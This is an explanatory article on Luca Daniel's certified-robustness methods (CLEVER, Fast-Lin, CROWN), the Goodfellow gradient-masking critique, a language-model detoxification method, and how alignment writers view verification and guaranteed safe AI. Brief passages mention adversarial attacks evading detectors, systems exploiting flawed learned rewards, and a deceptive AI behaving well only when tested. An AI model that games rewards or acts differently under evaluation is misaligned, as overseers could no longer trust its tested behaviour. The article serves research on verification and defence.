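# Luca Daniel's certified robustness research and its relevance to AI alignment

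## What is certified robustness, and what has Luca Daniel worked on?

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that a neural network's answer will stay the same when its input changes by a small amount. Luca Daniel, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-authored three 2018 papers that introduced the methods CLEVER, Fast-Lin and CROWN. Given a trained network and an input such as a photograph, Fast-Lin and CROWN compute a size of change below which the answer is guaranteed to stay the same. CLEVER estimates this size without proving it.

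Such results are relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Testing alone leaves many defects undiscovered, and the abstract of *A Gentle Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Neider, 2025) describes the defects of neural networks as "notoriously difficult to detect and correct". A family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI would have a verifier prove that a system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of its surroundings.

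### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Researchers described the effect in image classifiers in 2013 and later found it in speech recognition, malware detection and reading comprehension. Such inputs "fool a neural network into making mistakes that a human wouldn't", as the MIT graduate student Vincent Tjeng put it in Robohub's *How to tell whether machine learning systems are robust enough*. Tjeng's team studied a network that reads handwritten digits and found that it would misread around 4 percent of the test images if they were changed slightly. Perception errors matter more when a machine acts on them. A researcher in the Future of Life Institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017) gives the example of a robot that mistakes a wall for an object, goes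 to fetch it and hits the wall.

A classifier takes an input x₀, which is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture. It computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the class chosen for x₀ minus the score of a rival class, and the answer changes when a margin falls below zero. Proving anything about "slight" changes to the input requires a measure of their size. For a change δ added to x₀, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

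The two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If only one pixel shifts, by 0.28, both norms are 0.28. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 therefore permits faint noise over the whole picture but rules out the single visible dot, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.28 permits either.

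The ball of radius ε around an input x₀ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀, and a norm-bounded perturbation is a change that stays inside this ball. By choosing the norm and ε, the analyst fixes the threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make. The CLEVER paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), defines the minimum adversarial distortion of an input as the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. This distortion depends on both the input and the network, so the same classifier may have a large minimum distortion for one picture of a seven and a very small one for another.

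### Why an attack cannot show that a network is safe

If an attack algorithm finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3 from a picture, the picture's minimum adversarial distortion is at most 0.3. A better attack may lower this upper bound by finding an example at 0.1. If the algorithm finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist that another algorithm, or the same one with more computing time, would find.

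Researchers nevertheless measured robustness for years by attacking networks and recording how often an attack succeeded and how large a change it needed. Weng and colleagues objected that this measure confuses the strength of the network with the strength of the attack. Their argument rests partly on adversarial training, in which developers attack a network, label the resulting examples correctly and train the network on them. The network then resists those attacks, but others can still fool it. Other defences also failed. One attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

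Security requires a lower bound, a number that the minimum adversarial distortion cannot fall below. A proved lower bound is a certificate. If the certificate for a picture is 0.05, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the answer, even if it comes from an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. Together with the attack at 0.3, this certificate places the minimum distortion between 0.05 and 0.3. *How CLEVER is your neural network*, an IBM Research slide deck by Daniel's co-author Pin-Yu Chen, contrasts testing by attack, which gives no guarantee against unseen threats, with verification, which can supply a certificate for limited attack strength.

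Zero is always a valid lower bound, but it is useless. It is harder to find a bound that is proved, reasonably close to the true value and quick to compute, which is the stated aim of the Fast-Lin paper, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

### The cost of an exact answer

A verifier is a procedure that tries to prove a property of a network, in this case that no input in a given ball changes the network's answer. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete verifier certifies every true one, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound, but achieving both takes a lot of computation.

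The reason is easy to see in networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. If we know which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to bound over a ball. But some neurons may switch as the input moves around the ball. If n neurons can switch, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good solvers skip most of these combinations, but none is guaranteed to do so every time. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

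Katz's team built one of the first exact solvers for these networks, Reluplex, which splits the problem in two at an undecided neuron only when necessary. Even so, in 2017, checking a single data point on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons could take a few hours, according to Weng and colleagues. Exact methods have improved since, and Robohub reported that Tjeng's ran three orders of magnitude faster than comparable techniques. Faster solvers can handle larger problems in practice, but they don't eliminate the worst case.

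Even approximating the minimum distortion is hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons and distortion is measured by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). For a network of 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, so a fast method may come much closer on the networks people actually train. Fast-Lin and CROWN rely on this possibility. They are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify an input that is in fact safe.

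### From circuits to neural networks

Daniel came to this problem from hardware simulation. He is on the faculty of MIT's *Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science* and is a principal investigator at the MIT Research Laboratory of Electronics. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. The laboratory's biography page, *Luca Daniel*, describes his subject as numerical techniques and lists applications from radio-frequency circuits, silicon photonics and magnetic resonance scanners to the robustness of deep neural networks. Two of his long-standing interests are model order reduction, which replaces a very large set of equations with a small one that behaves almost identically, and uncertainty quantification, which calculates how much a device's behaviour can change when its parameters vary.

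The second of these is similar to asking how much a network's output can change when its input changes. The publication list in *Luca Daniel*, from MIT Microsystems Technology Laboratories, includes a 2010 paper on compact models of analog circuits with "Robustness Certification" in its title, eight years before the neural network papers. At least one student also moved from circuits to neural networks. A profile on the website of the MIT Computational Prototyping Group, which Daniel leads with Jacob White, describes three years of work on uncertainty in photonic circuits, then a turn to machine learning in September 2016 and later to the robustness of neural networks.

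Daniel is the last author on all three 2018 papers, a position computer scientists usually give to a senior researcher. Tsui-Wei Weng, then at MIT, and Huan Zhang, then at the University of California, Davis, contributed equally as first authors on CLEVER and Fast-Lin. CROWN lists Zhang first and Weng second. Chen, a principal research scientist at IBM according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's page *Pin-Yu Chen*, co-authored CLEVER and CROWN but not Fast-Lin.

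In November 2018, Daniel gave a talk called "Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" at *Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, a symposium held by the MIT Quest for Intelligence. Aleksander Madry, an MIT computer scientist who opened the event, later told MIT News' *3Q* that Daniel's aim was to develop "a way to measure the resilience of a deep learning system". Madry added that users need to be able to measure the reliability of each of a model's outputs, which fits a method that computes a separate bound for every input. Madry placed this work within the field's wider shift from achieving good average performance to improving worst-case performance.

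The risks named in this research were accidents and attacks on deployed systems. The two papers led by Weng and Zhang mention self-driving cars, malware detection and aircraft control. *Analysis and Quantification of the Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Boopathy, an undergraduate whom Daniel supervised in 2018–19, mentions fatal accidents and unfair discrimination. Web and news searches found no public statement by Daniel on alignment, catastrophic risk or AI governance.

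### The self-detoxification paper

One later paper, *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does use the word "aligning" in its first sentence. It presents a way to make a language model produce less abusive text without retraining it. Ching-Yun Ko, the lead author, was Daniel's doctoral student, and Daniel is again the last author.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one. The method, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), changes those probabilities. It needs a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text, which Ko and colleagues derive from the model's own embeddings, the vectors that represent text inside the model. They fed the model about two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity and recorded the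 embedding of each. The 1.4 million comments rated exactly zero counted as non-toxic and the other 600,000 as toxic. They then treated the two groups as bell-shaped clouds with different centres and the same spread, so that a formula gives a flat boundary between them without further training.

During writing, SASA tries out each candidate token at the end of the text so far and measures on which side of the boundary the result falls, and how far from it. (The paper's name for this signed distance is "margin", a different quantity from the margin between class scores.) A standard function, the softmax, turns the distances into weights mᵢ between 0 and 1. The new probability of token i is then proportional to

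pᵢ · exp(β mᵢ),

where pᵢ is the original probability and β sets the strength of the steering. In one example the prompt is a string of insults that breaks off at "I wish you". The original model gives "die" a probability of 0.03 as the next word, and SASA cuts it to 0.003.

The team tested the method by having models continue each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and scoring the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The table gives results for Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, at the strongest setting tested (β = 500). The first figure in each cell is the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The second is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that the rater classed as toxic. RAD, the main competing method, was published in 2023 and steers the model's output with a separately trained reward model.

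| Prompts | Unmodified model | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.323 / 19.0% | 0.143 / 2.7% | 0.101 / 2.1% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, challenging | 0.870 / 97.4% | 0.481 / 49.9% | 0.426 / 44.7% |
| AttaQ | 0.468 / 37.9% | 0.264 / 8.5% | 0.142 / 1.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, SASA cut the share for the challenging prompts from 89.2 to 17.1 percent. Ko and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of an aligned model carry more information about toxicity. Detoxification also made the text less fluent. With Llama-2-7b, perplexity on the challenging prompts, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, rose from 5.28 to 7.20. MIT's article *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) says at the start that detoxification comes without loss of fluency, but later reports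 that stronger detoxification went with less fluent text in every case, and the tables support the later statement.

Ko and colleagues prove that, at each step, their formula strikes the best possible balance between a high expected weight mᵢ and closeness to the model's original probabilities. This does not limit how often toxic text comes out, because the formula multiplies each probability by a positive number, so any token that was possible before remains possible, however toxic. The boundary can also be wrong, since it is only as good as the model's own embeddings, and Ko and colleagues list continuations in which SASA completed a swear word that the prompt had begun. A certificate in the sense of Fast-Lin would need a proved bound that holds for every prompt in a defined set, as well as a formal definition of what counts as toxic. Ko and colleagues note that there is no consensus on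 that definition across cultures.

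## How do CLEVER, Fast-Lin and CROWN work?

A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences between CLEVER, Fast-Lin and CROWN visible. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons, and its margin is

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the starting point (1, 1), the margin is ReLU(2) − ReLU(0) = 2. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit). No allowed change reduces the margin more than lowering x₂ to 1 − ε. The first neuron then outputs 2 − ε and the second outputs ε, so the margin is 2 − 2ε. It reaches zero at ε = 1, so the minimum adversarial distortion is 1 and a valid certificate for this input can be at most 1.

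### CLEVER

If a margin of 2 can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 1. CLEVER applies this reasoning to any classifier. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin over a rival class can change within a ball of radius R around the input. Then no change smaller than

min(margin / L, R)

can make the rival class win. The cap at R is necessary because L describes only the ball. For larger changes the constant might not apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper on a software library that includes CLEVER, points out. If the attacker is content with any wrong answer, the bound is the smallest of the values for all the rival classes.

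L comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each input. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can change every input at once, so the rates add up, and L is the largest sum of their absolute values anywhere in the ball. In the example with R = 1, the margin is 2x₂ where x₁ is larger than x₂, so the gradient is (0, 2). Where x₁ is smaller, the margin is x₁ + x₂ and the gradient is (1, 1). Both sums are 2, so L = 2 and the bound is min(2/2, 1) = 1, which equals the true value.

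Nobody can list the gradients like this for a large network. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general. Weng and colleagues therefore estimate L. They draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the size of the gradient at each and keep the largest. They repeat this 500 times, but all 500 maxima may still be below L, since random points seldom hit the steepest spot.

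CLEVER extrapolates from these maxima using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its theorems shows that if the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, settle into a distribution, it must belong to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end-point, a value that the maxima approach but never pass. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses its end-point as the estimate of L. In the small example, every sample gives 2, so no extrapolation is needed and the CLEVER score is 1.

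CLEVER needs only gradients, so it works on networks far too large for the exact solvers of the time. Weng and colleagues ran it on three classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection: ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet. Usually 50 to 100 batches were enough. On one graphics card, that takes roughly 7 to 15 minutes per image and rival class for Inception-v3, the slowest of the three. With randomly chosen rival classes, the average ℓ2 scores were 0.30 for ResNet-50, 0.47 for Inception-v3 and 0.44 for MobileNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed average changes of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60 on the same three networks.

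The average estimated lower bound is below the average attack size, as it should be, but a true lower bound must be below the size of every successful attack on every image. On MobileNet and ResNet-50, the ℓ2 score exceeded the size of a successful attack for up to 4 percent of images, and on Inception-v3 for 15 to 25 percent, depending on the rival class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small, and in the ℓ∞ norm it never occurred on these three networks. The results were worse for one small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. With the runner-up class as the target, the average ℓ2 score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded with an average change of 0.262.

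*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) later compared CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant L with those of a validated method, whose results are guaranteed. CLEVER's estimates were almost always too low, by about 1 percent on average. Even a small underestimate is unsafe, because dividing by too small an L gives too large a score. CLEVER also made one large error, which only the validated method could confirm. At one stage in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER put L at about 127, although it stayed below 4 at every other stage.

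### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Ian Goodfellow (2018) summarized the general problem in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a staircase function that rounds each input up to the next of many closely spaced levels, for instance 255 per unit. Applying it to a network's inputs barely changes the network's answers. But the function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is almost certainly zero.

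Suppose the ball in the small example is larger, with R = 5, the radius Weng and colleagues used in their experiments. Without the staircase, L is still 2 and the score is still 1. With it, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the score rises to the cap of 5, even though an attacker still needs a change of only about 1.

CLEVER's theory covers only functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase with sudden jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant L finite but enormous, so the theory applies. The formula margin / L would then correctly give a tiny bound. But random sampling almost never lands on a ramp, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance arbitrarily small.

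Networks can also lose their gradients by accident. A sigmoid neuron's output levels off for large inputs, and the curve can become so flat that a computer rounds its gradient to zero. Goodfellow's most practical complaint is that a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites his argument and agrees that CLEVER "has a soundness problem".

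Weng, Zhang, Daniel and other CLEVER developers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), arguing that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes an input. A designer who knows about a staircase can work around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from research on attacks. The network runs normally, but the gradient calculation treats the staircase as if it returned its input unchanged, which is nearly true.

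They tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, behind each of two transformations that block gradients. One cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with compression, so the transformations no longer inflated the score.

The reply also introduces a second-order version of CLEVER for smooth networks, which takes curvature into account. If b is the size of the gradient at the input itself and a is the largest curvature in the ball, the margin at distance r is at least

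margin at the start − b·r − ½·a·r²,

and the score is the distance at which this expression reaches zero, again with a cap at R. On a CIFAR-10 network the second-order score was the larger one for 82 percent of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24 percent when it was a random class.

BPDA handles the staircase example when the designer knows the staircase is there. Failures can still be silent, because nothing in the procedure warns a user about a flat region that nobody has noticed. Weng and colleagues also point out that they compute gradients from the scores before the final layer squashes them, which avoids one common place where gradients vanish, but sigmoid neurons deeper inside the network can still level off. They say CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails" (backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients). The second-order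 score is also an estimate, because the curvature a, like L, comes from random samples.

### Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin replaces sampling with proof. For each neuron it computes a range, from l to u, that the neuron's input z cannot leave while the network's input stays in the ball. If the range does not cross zero, the neuron stays on or stays off throughout the ball and needs no approximation. When l is negative and u positive, it may switch, and Fast-Lin encloses its ReLU between two parallel lines:

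u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. Replacing the ReLUs with these lines gives a linear function of the original inputs that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. A short formula gives that function's minimum over the ball.

In the example, the first neuron's input runs from 2 − 2ε to 2 + 2ε, so the neuron is always on for ε below 1. The second neuron's input runs from −2ε to 2ε, which gives a slope of 1/2. This neuron enters the margin with a minus sign, so a lower bound on the margin needs the neuron's upper line, (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Therefore

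g ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − ε = ½x₁ + 1½x₂ − ε.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs fall to 1 − ε, where it equals 2 − 3ε. This is positive for ε below 2/3, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 2/3, compared with the true radius of 1.

Interval arithmetic, which keeps only the range of each neuron, does worse. The first neuron outputs at least 2 − 2ε and the second at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 2 − 4ε and the certified radius is 1/2. But these two extremes cannot occur together, since the first requires a low x₁ and the second a high one. Fast-Lin keeps x₁ in the formula, so the x₁ terms from the two neurons partly cancel.

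In a deeper network, the calculation goes layer by layer. The ball determines the ranges in the first layer, and those ranges determine the lines there. The lines then give the ranges in the second layer, and so on to the output. A binary search then finds the largest ε at which the lower bound on the margin is still positive. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer bounds from the theory of linear programming.

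The Fast-Lin paper also presents Fast-Lip, which keeps CLEVER's formula but uses a proven upper limit on L. It finds the worst-case rate for each input separately. In the example, the rates for x₁ and x₂ are at most 1 and 2, so L is at most 3 and the certified radius is again 2/3. In deep networks, where many neurons may switch, Fast-Lip's certified radii were much smaller than Fast-Lin's.

The table shows average ℓ∞ results that Weng and colleagues report for 100 test images with random rival classes. The exact values come from Reluplex, which could handle only the two smallest networks.

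| Data and network | Fast-Lin certificate | CLEVER estimate | Exact minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | not feasible | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, 2,048 neurons each | 0.0009 | 0.0131 | not feasible | 0.0187 |

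On the small networks, the exact distortion was mostly two to three times the certificate, and 3.4 times in the worst case. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. For the three-layer network in the table, Fast-Lin took 6 milliseconds per image, while Reluplex took 11.6 hours. Fast-Lin could also handle networks with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on a single processor core. The network in the table's last row took 37 seconds.

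The certificates shrink quickly as networks grow, because looseness in each layer's bounds widens the ranges in the next. In the last row, the attack needed a change about 20 times the certificate. The true minimum lies between the two, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from a loose bound and how much from a weak attack. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a certificate of 0.0009 is smaller than one step.

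The certificates are more useful for comparing defences. For a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, adversarial training raised the average certificate from 0.022 to 0.173. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened predictions, raised it only to 0.038.

### Why no fast method can always be close

The Fast-Lin paper's proof of the ln n limit on approximating the minimum ℓ1 distortion starts from the set cover problem. Given n elements and a collection of subsets, the problem is to find the fewest subsets that together contain every element.

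Weng and colleagues turn any such problem into a ReLU network. Each subset becomes an input, and setting that input to 1 means choosing the subset. Each element becomes a hidden neuron that outputs 1 if at least one chosen subset contains the element. The network's output is positive only when all n hidden neurons output 1, which means the chosen subsets cover every element.

Now start with every input at zero. Choosing k subsets changes k inputs by 1 each, a change with an ℓ1 norm of k, so the smallest change that alters the answer equals the size of the smallest cover. A fast and accurate approximation of the distortion would therefore be a fast and accurate approximation of set cover, and complexity theorists had already ruled that out unless P = NP. (This version allows only inputs of 0 and 1. The full proof extends the result to real numbers.)

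### CROWN

The two lines in Fast-Lin are parallel, but soundness does not require this. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which uses this freedom to choose the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN.

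For example, suppose a neuron's input z ranges from l = −1.5 to u = 0.5 and the neuron enters the margin with weight +1, so a lower bound on the margin uses the line below the neuron's ReLU. Fast-Lin gives that line a slope of 0.5/2 = 0.25, so it falls to −0.375 at z = −1.5, although a ReLU never outputs less than zero. A line with slope 0 gives the true minimum, 0. CROWN uses slope 0 when u is smaller than |l| and slope 1 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

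A smaller area usually gives a better bound, but not always. For a range from −0.5 to 1.5, CROWN's rule gives a lower line with slope 1, which falls to −0.5, while Fast-Lin's falls only to −0.375. Later tools built on CROWN search for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. In the two-input example, CROWN certifies the same 2/3 as Fast-Lin because the bound uses only the uncertain neuron's upper line, which is the same in both methods.

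Zhang and colleagues report that, on large ReLU networks, CROWN's average certificates were 19 to 21 percent larger than Fast-Lin's for a four-layer MNIST network and 26 percent larger for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but took about twice as long to compute. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ∞ certificate rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The attack reported in the Fast-Lin paper for that network needed an average change of 0.0218, about 13 times CROWN's average certificate.

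CROWN also covers networks that use activation functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Both are S-shaped curves that bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Where the curve bends downwards over a neuron's whole input range, CROWN uses a tangent as the upper line and a straight line between the curve's two ends as the lower line. Where it bends upwards, the two swap. If the range includes zero, CROWN draws a line from each end of the curve that just touches it on the other side of zero, and finds the point of contact by binary search. Once every neuron has an upper and a lower line, the rest of the calculation is the same as for ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 20 percent.

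## How have safety and alignment writers treated guarantees of this kind?

Writers on AI safety wanted worst-case guarantees before CLEVER existed, but they expected that proofs about large networks would take too much computation and that nobody would know how to write down the property to be proved. Fast-Lin and CROWN reduce the computation needed, and they avoid the second problem by proving a very simple property.

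### Early hopes and doubts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. One is distributional change, in which a system meets data unlike its training data. A cleaning robot that learned its job in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets. A system facing unfamiliar data should usually do well, and should notice when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a human.

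Amodei and colleagues compare the goal to a contract in software engineering. Most learned systems come with a brittle contract, under which they only have to work if the new data follow the same distribution as the training data. That condition is rarely met and hard to check. A certificate is a better contract in one respect, since it holds for any input within ε of a given input, whatever distribution it comes from. But it doesn't help a robot notice its mistakes, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every input within that distance, and a verifier will then certify it.

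Amodei and colleagues discuss adversarial examples in connection with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. If a neural network computes the reward, the system may find situations that this network wrongly scores as excellent. The system in training is then the attacker, and nothing limits it to situations close to normal inputs. They suggest adversarial training as a partial remedy.

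*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says little about formal verification. It recommends verifying parts of a system and praises the researchers who verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but it calls formal verification "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. In 2017, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a post on the machine learning security blog cleverhans, summed up the position: "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." Daniel's three papers came out the following year.

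Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, made a fuller case for verification in February 2018. He argued that good average performance is not enough, because a powerful system that fails only rarely may still do irreversible damage. He considered the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might prove impossible. Adversarial training alone did not reassure him, because some failures could take too long to find. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, yet the thirtieth could occur in the world on any day.

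Verification could rule out all the failures at once, but Christiano saw two problems with it. The first was the complexity of large models. He thought this might be manageable if developers trained a model to be easy to verify and proved only an undemanding property, one that the model satisfies with room to spare. The second was specification, which looked at first like "an unfixable deal-breaker", because nobody can write a formula for catastrophic behaviour. He offered three ways around it:

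- Developers could build a slow but reliable model of a human overseer and verify a fast system against it. The slow model never has to run in deployment.
- They could build stronger overseers step by step out of weaker ones, and use verification to carry trust from each step to the next. The first step would still need a trusted model.
- They could give an imaginary attacker extra moves that no real attacker has. If even this attacker cannot cause a catastrophe, no real one can, and the proof may be much shorter. A procedure that recognises catastrophes, extended to cover the extra moves, would replace the written specification.

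Fast-Lin, which appeared later that year, gives an imaginary attacker extra moves, as in Christiano's third idea, but keeps a written specification. The attacker may set each uncertain neuron to any value between the two lines, including combinations that no real picture could produce. Christiano's examples of verification were Reluplex and a paper on certified defences by another group. He found none of his three ideas satisfactory alone and expected partial solutions that would need to be combined with other methods. One reader objected that verification techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting human judgement takes a lot of time and effort.

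### Certification as one item on a longer list

Formal verification soon became a standard item on research agendas. DeepMind (2019) named it one of three ways to find and remove bugs in learned models, along with adversarial testing and robust learning.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divide the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They place certification under robustness, which makes it separate from alignment. They ask researchers to improve certifications "so that models have verifiable adversarial robustness". They also warn against concentrating on small ℓp changes, since an attacker trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to make it resemble a harmless program. The two requests are compatible, but the certificates in Daniel's 2018 papers meet only the first.

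In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI concluded that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance, and that this creates serious problems for existing alignment proposals. For example, a system trained on a learned reward, as discussed in *Concrete Problems*, can score higher by exploiting flaws in that reward. According to the FAR.AI paper, the safety community had often assumed that more capable and general systems would become robust naturally, but superhuman AlphaZero-style game-playing systems turned out to be highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

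### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious proposal for guarantees. David Dalrymple's 16 co-authors on the paper include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Dalrymple works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, which published his thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme in February 2024.

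They argue that tests cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

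A guaranteed safe AI system needs three components. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible, an upper bound on its probability or, more weakly, an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time. The verifier can also check each output before it takes effect, so the AI system may remain a black box.

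Formally, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system will observe. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because the odds may be unknown, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set. The model can therefore include people by listing a range of things they might do, without predicting which they will do.

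The model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if it is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37 percent.

Without a world model, they write, one can verify only the relation between inputs and outputs, even though the relation between inputs and outcomes is often what matters. For example, a certificate for a traffic-sign classifier can guarantee that the output remains "stop sign" when the pixels change slightly, but it does not cover brakes, wet roads or pedestrians.

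Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. They do not rate CROWN, but their definitions suggest the following placement.

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | A CROWN certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | None |
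| Safety specification | 0: none | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | 3: written by hand for a limited property |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a sound proof that humans can read and check | 9: a sound bound or proof |

The missing world model can count as level 5 or level 0, depending on the claim. The claim that the answer stays the same within the ball is level 5, because it concerns only the network's arithmetic and so is true in every possible world. If someone cites the same certificate as evidence that a car will stop, that is level 0, because all the assumptions about the car and the road are hidden.

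Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by level and want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. CLEVER would rank below CROWN, at level 6 or 7 at best. Those levels cover methods that would examine every case if they ran forever.

CROWN's main weakness is its specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that robustness, unlike most desirable properties, translates directly into a formula. "Do no harm" is not so easily translated. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Somebody would have to supply the default and the value of each outcome, and Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

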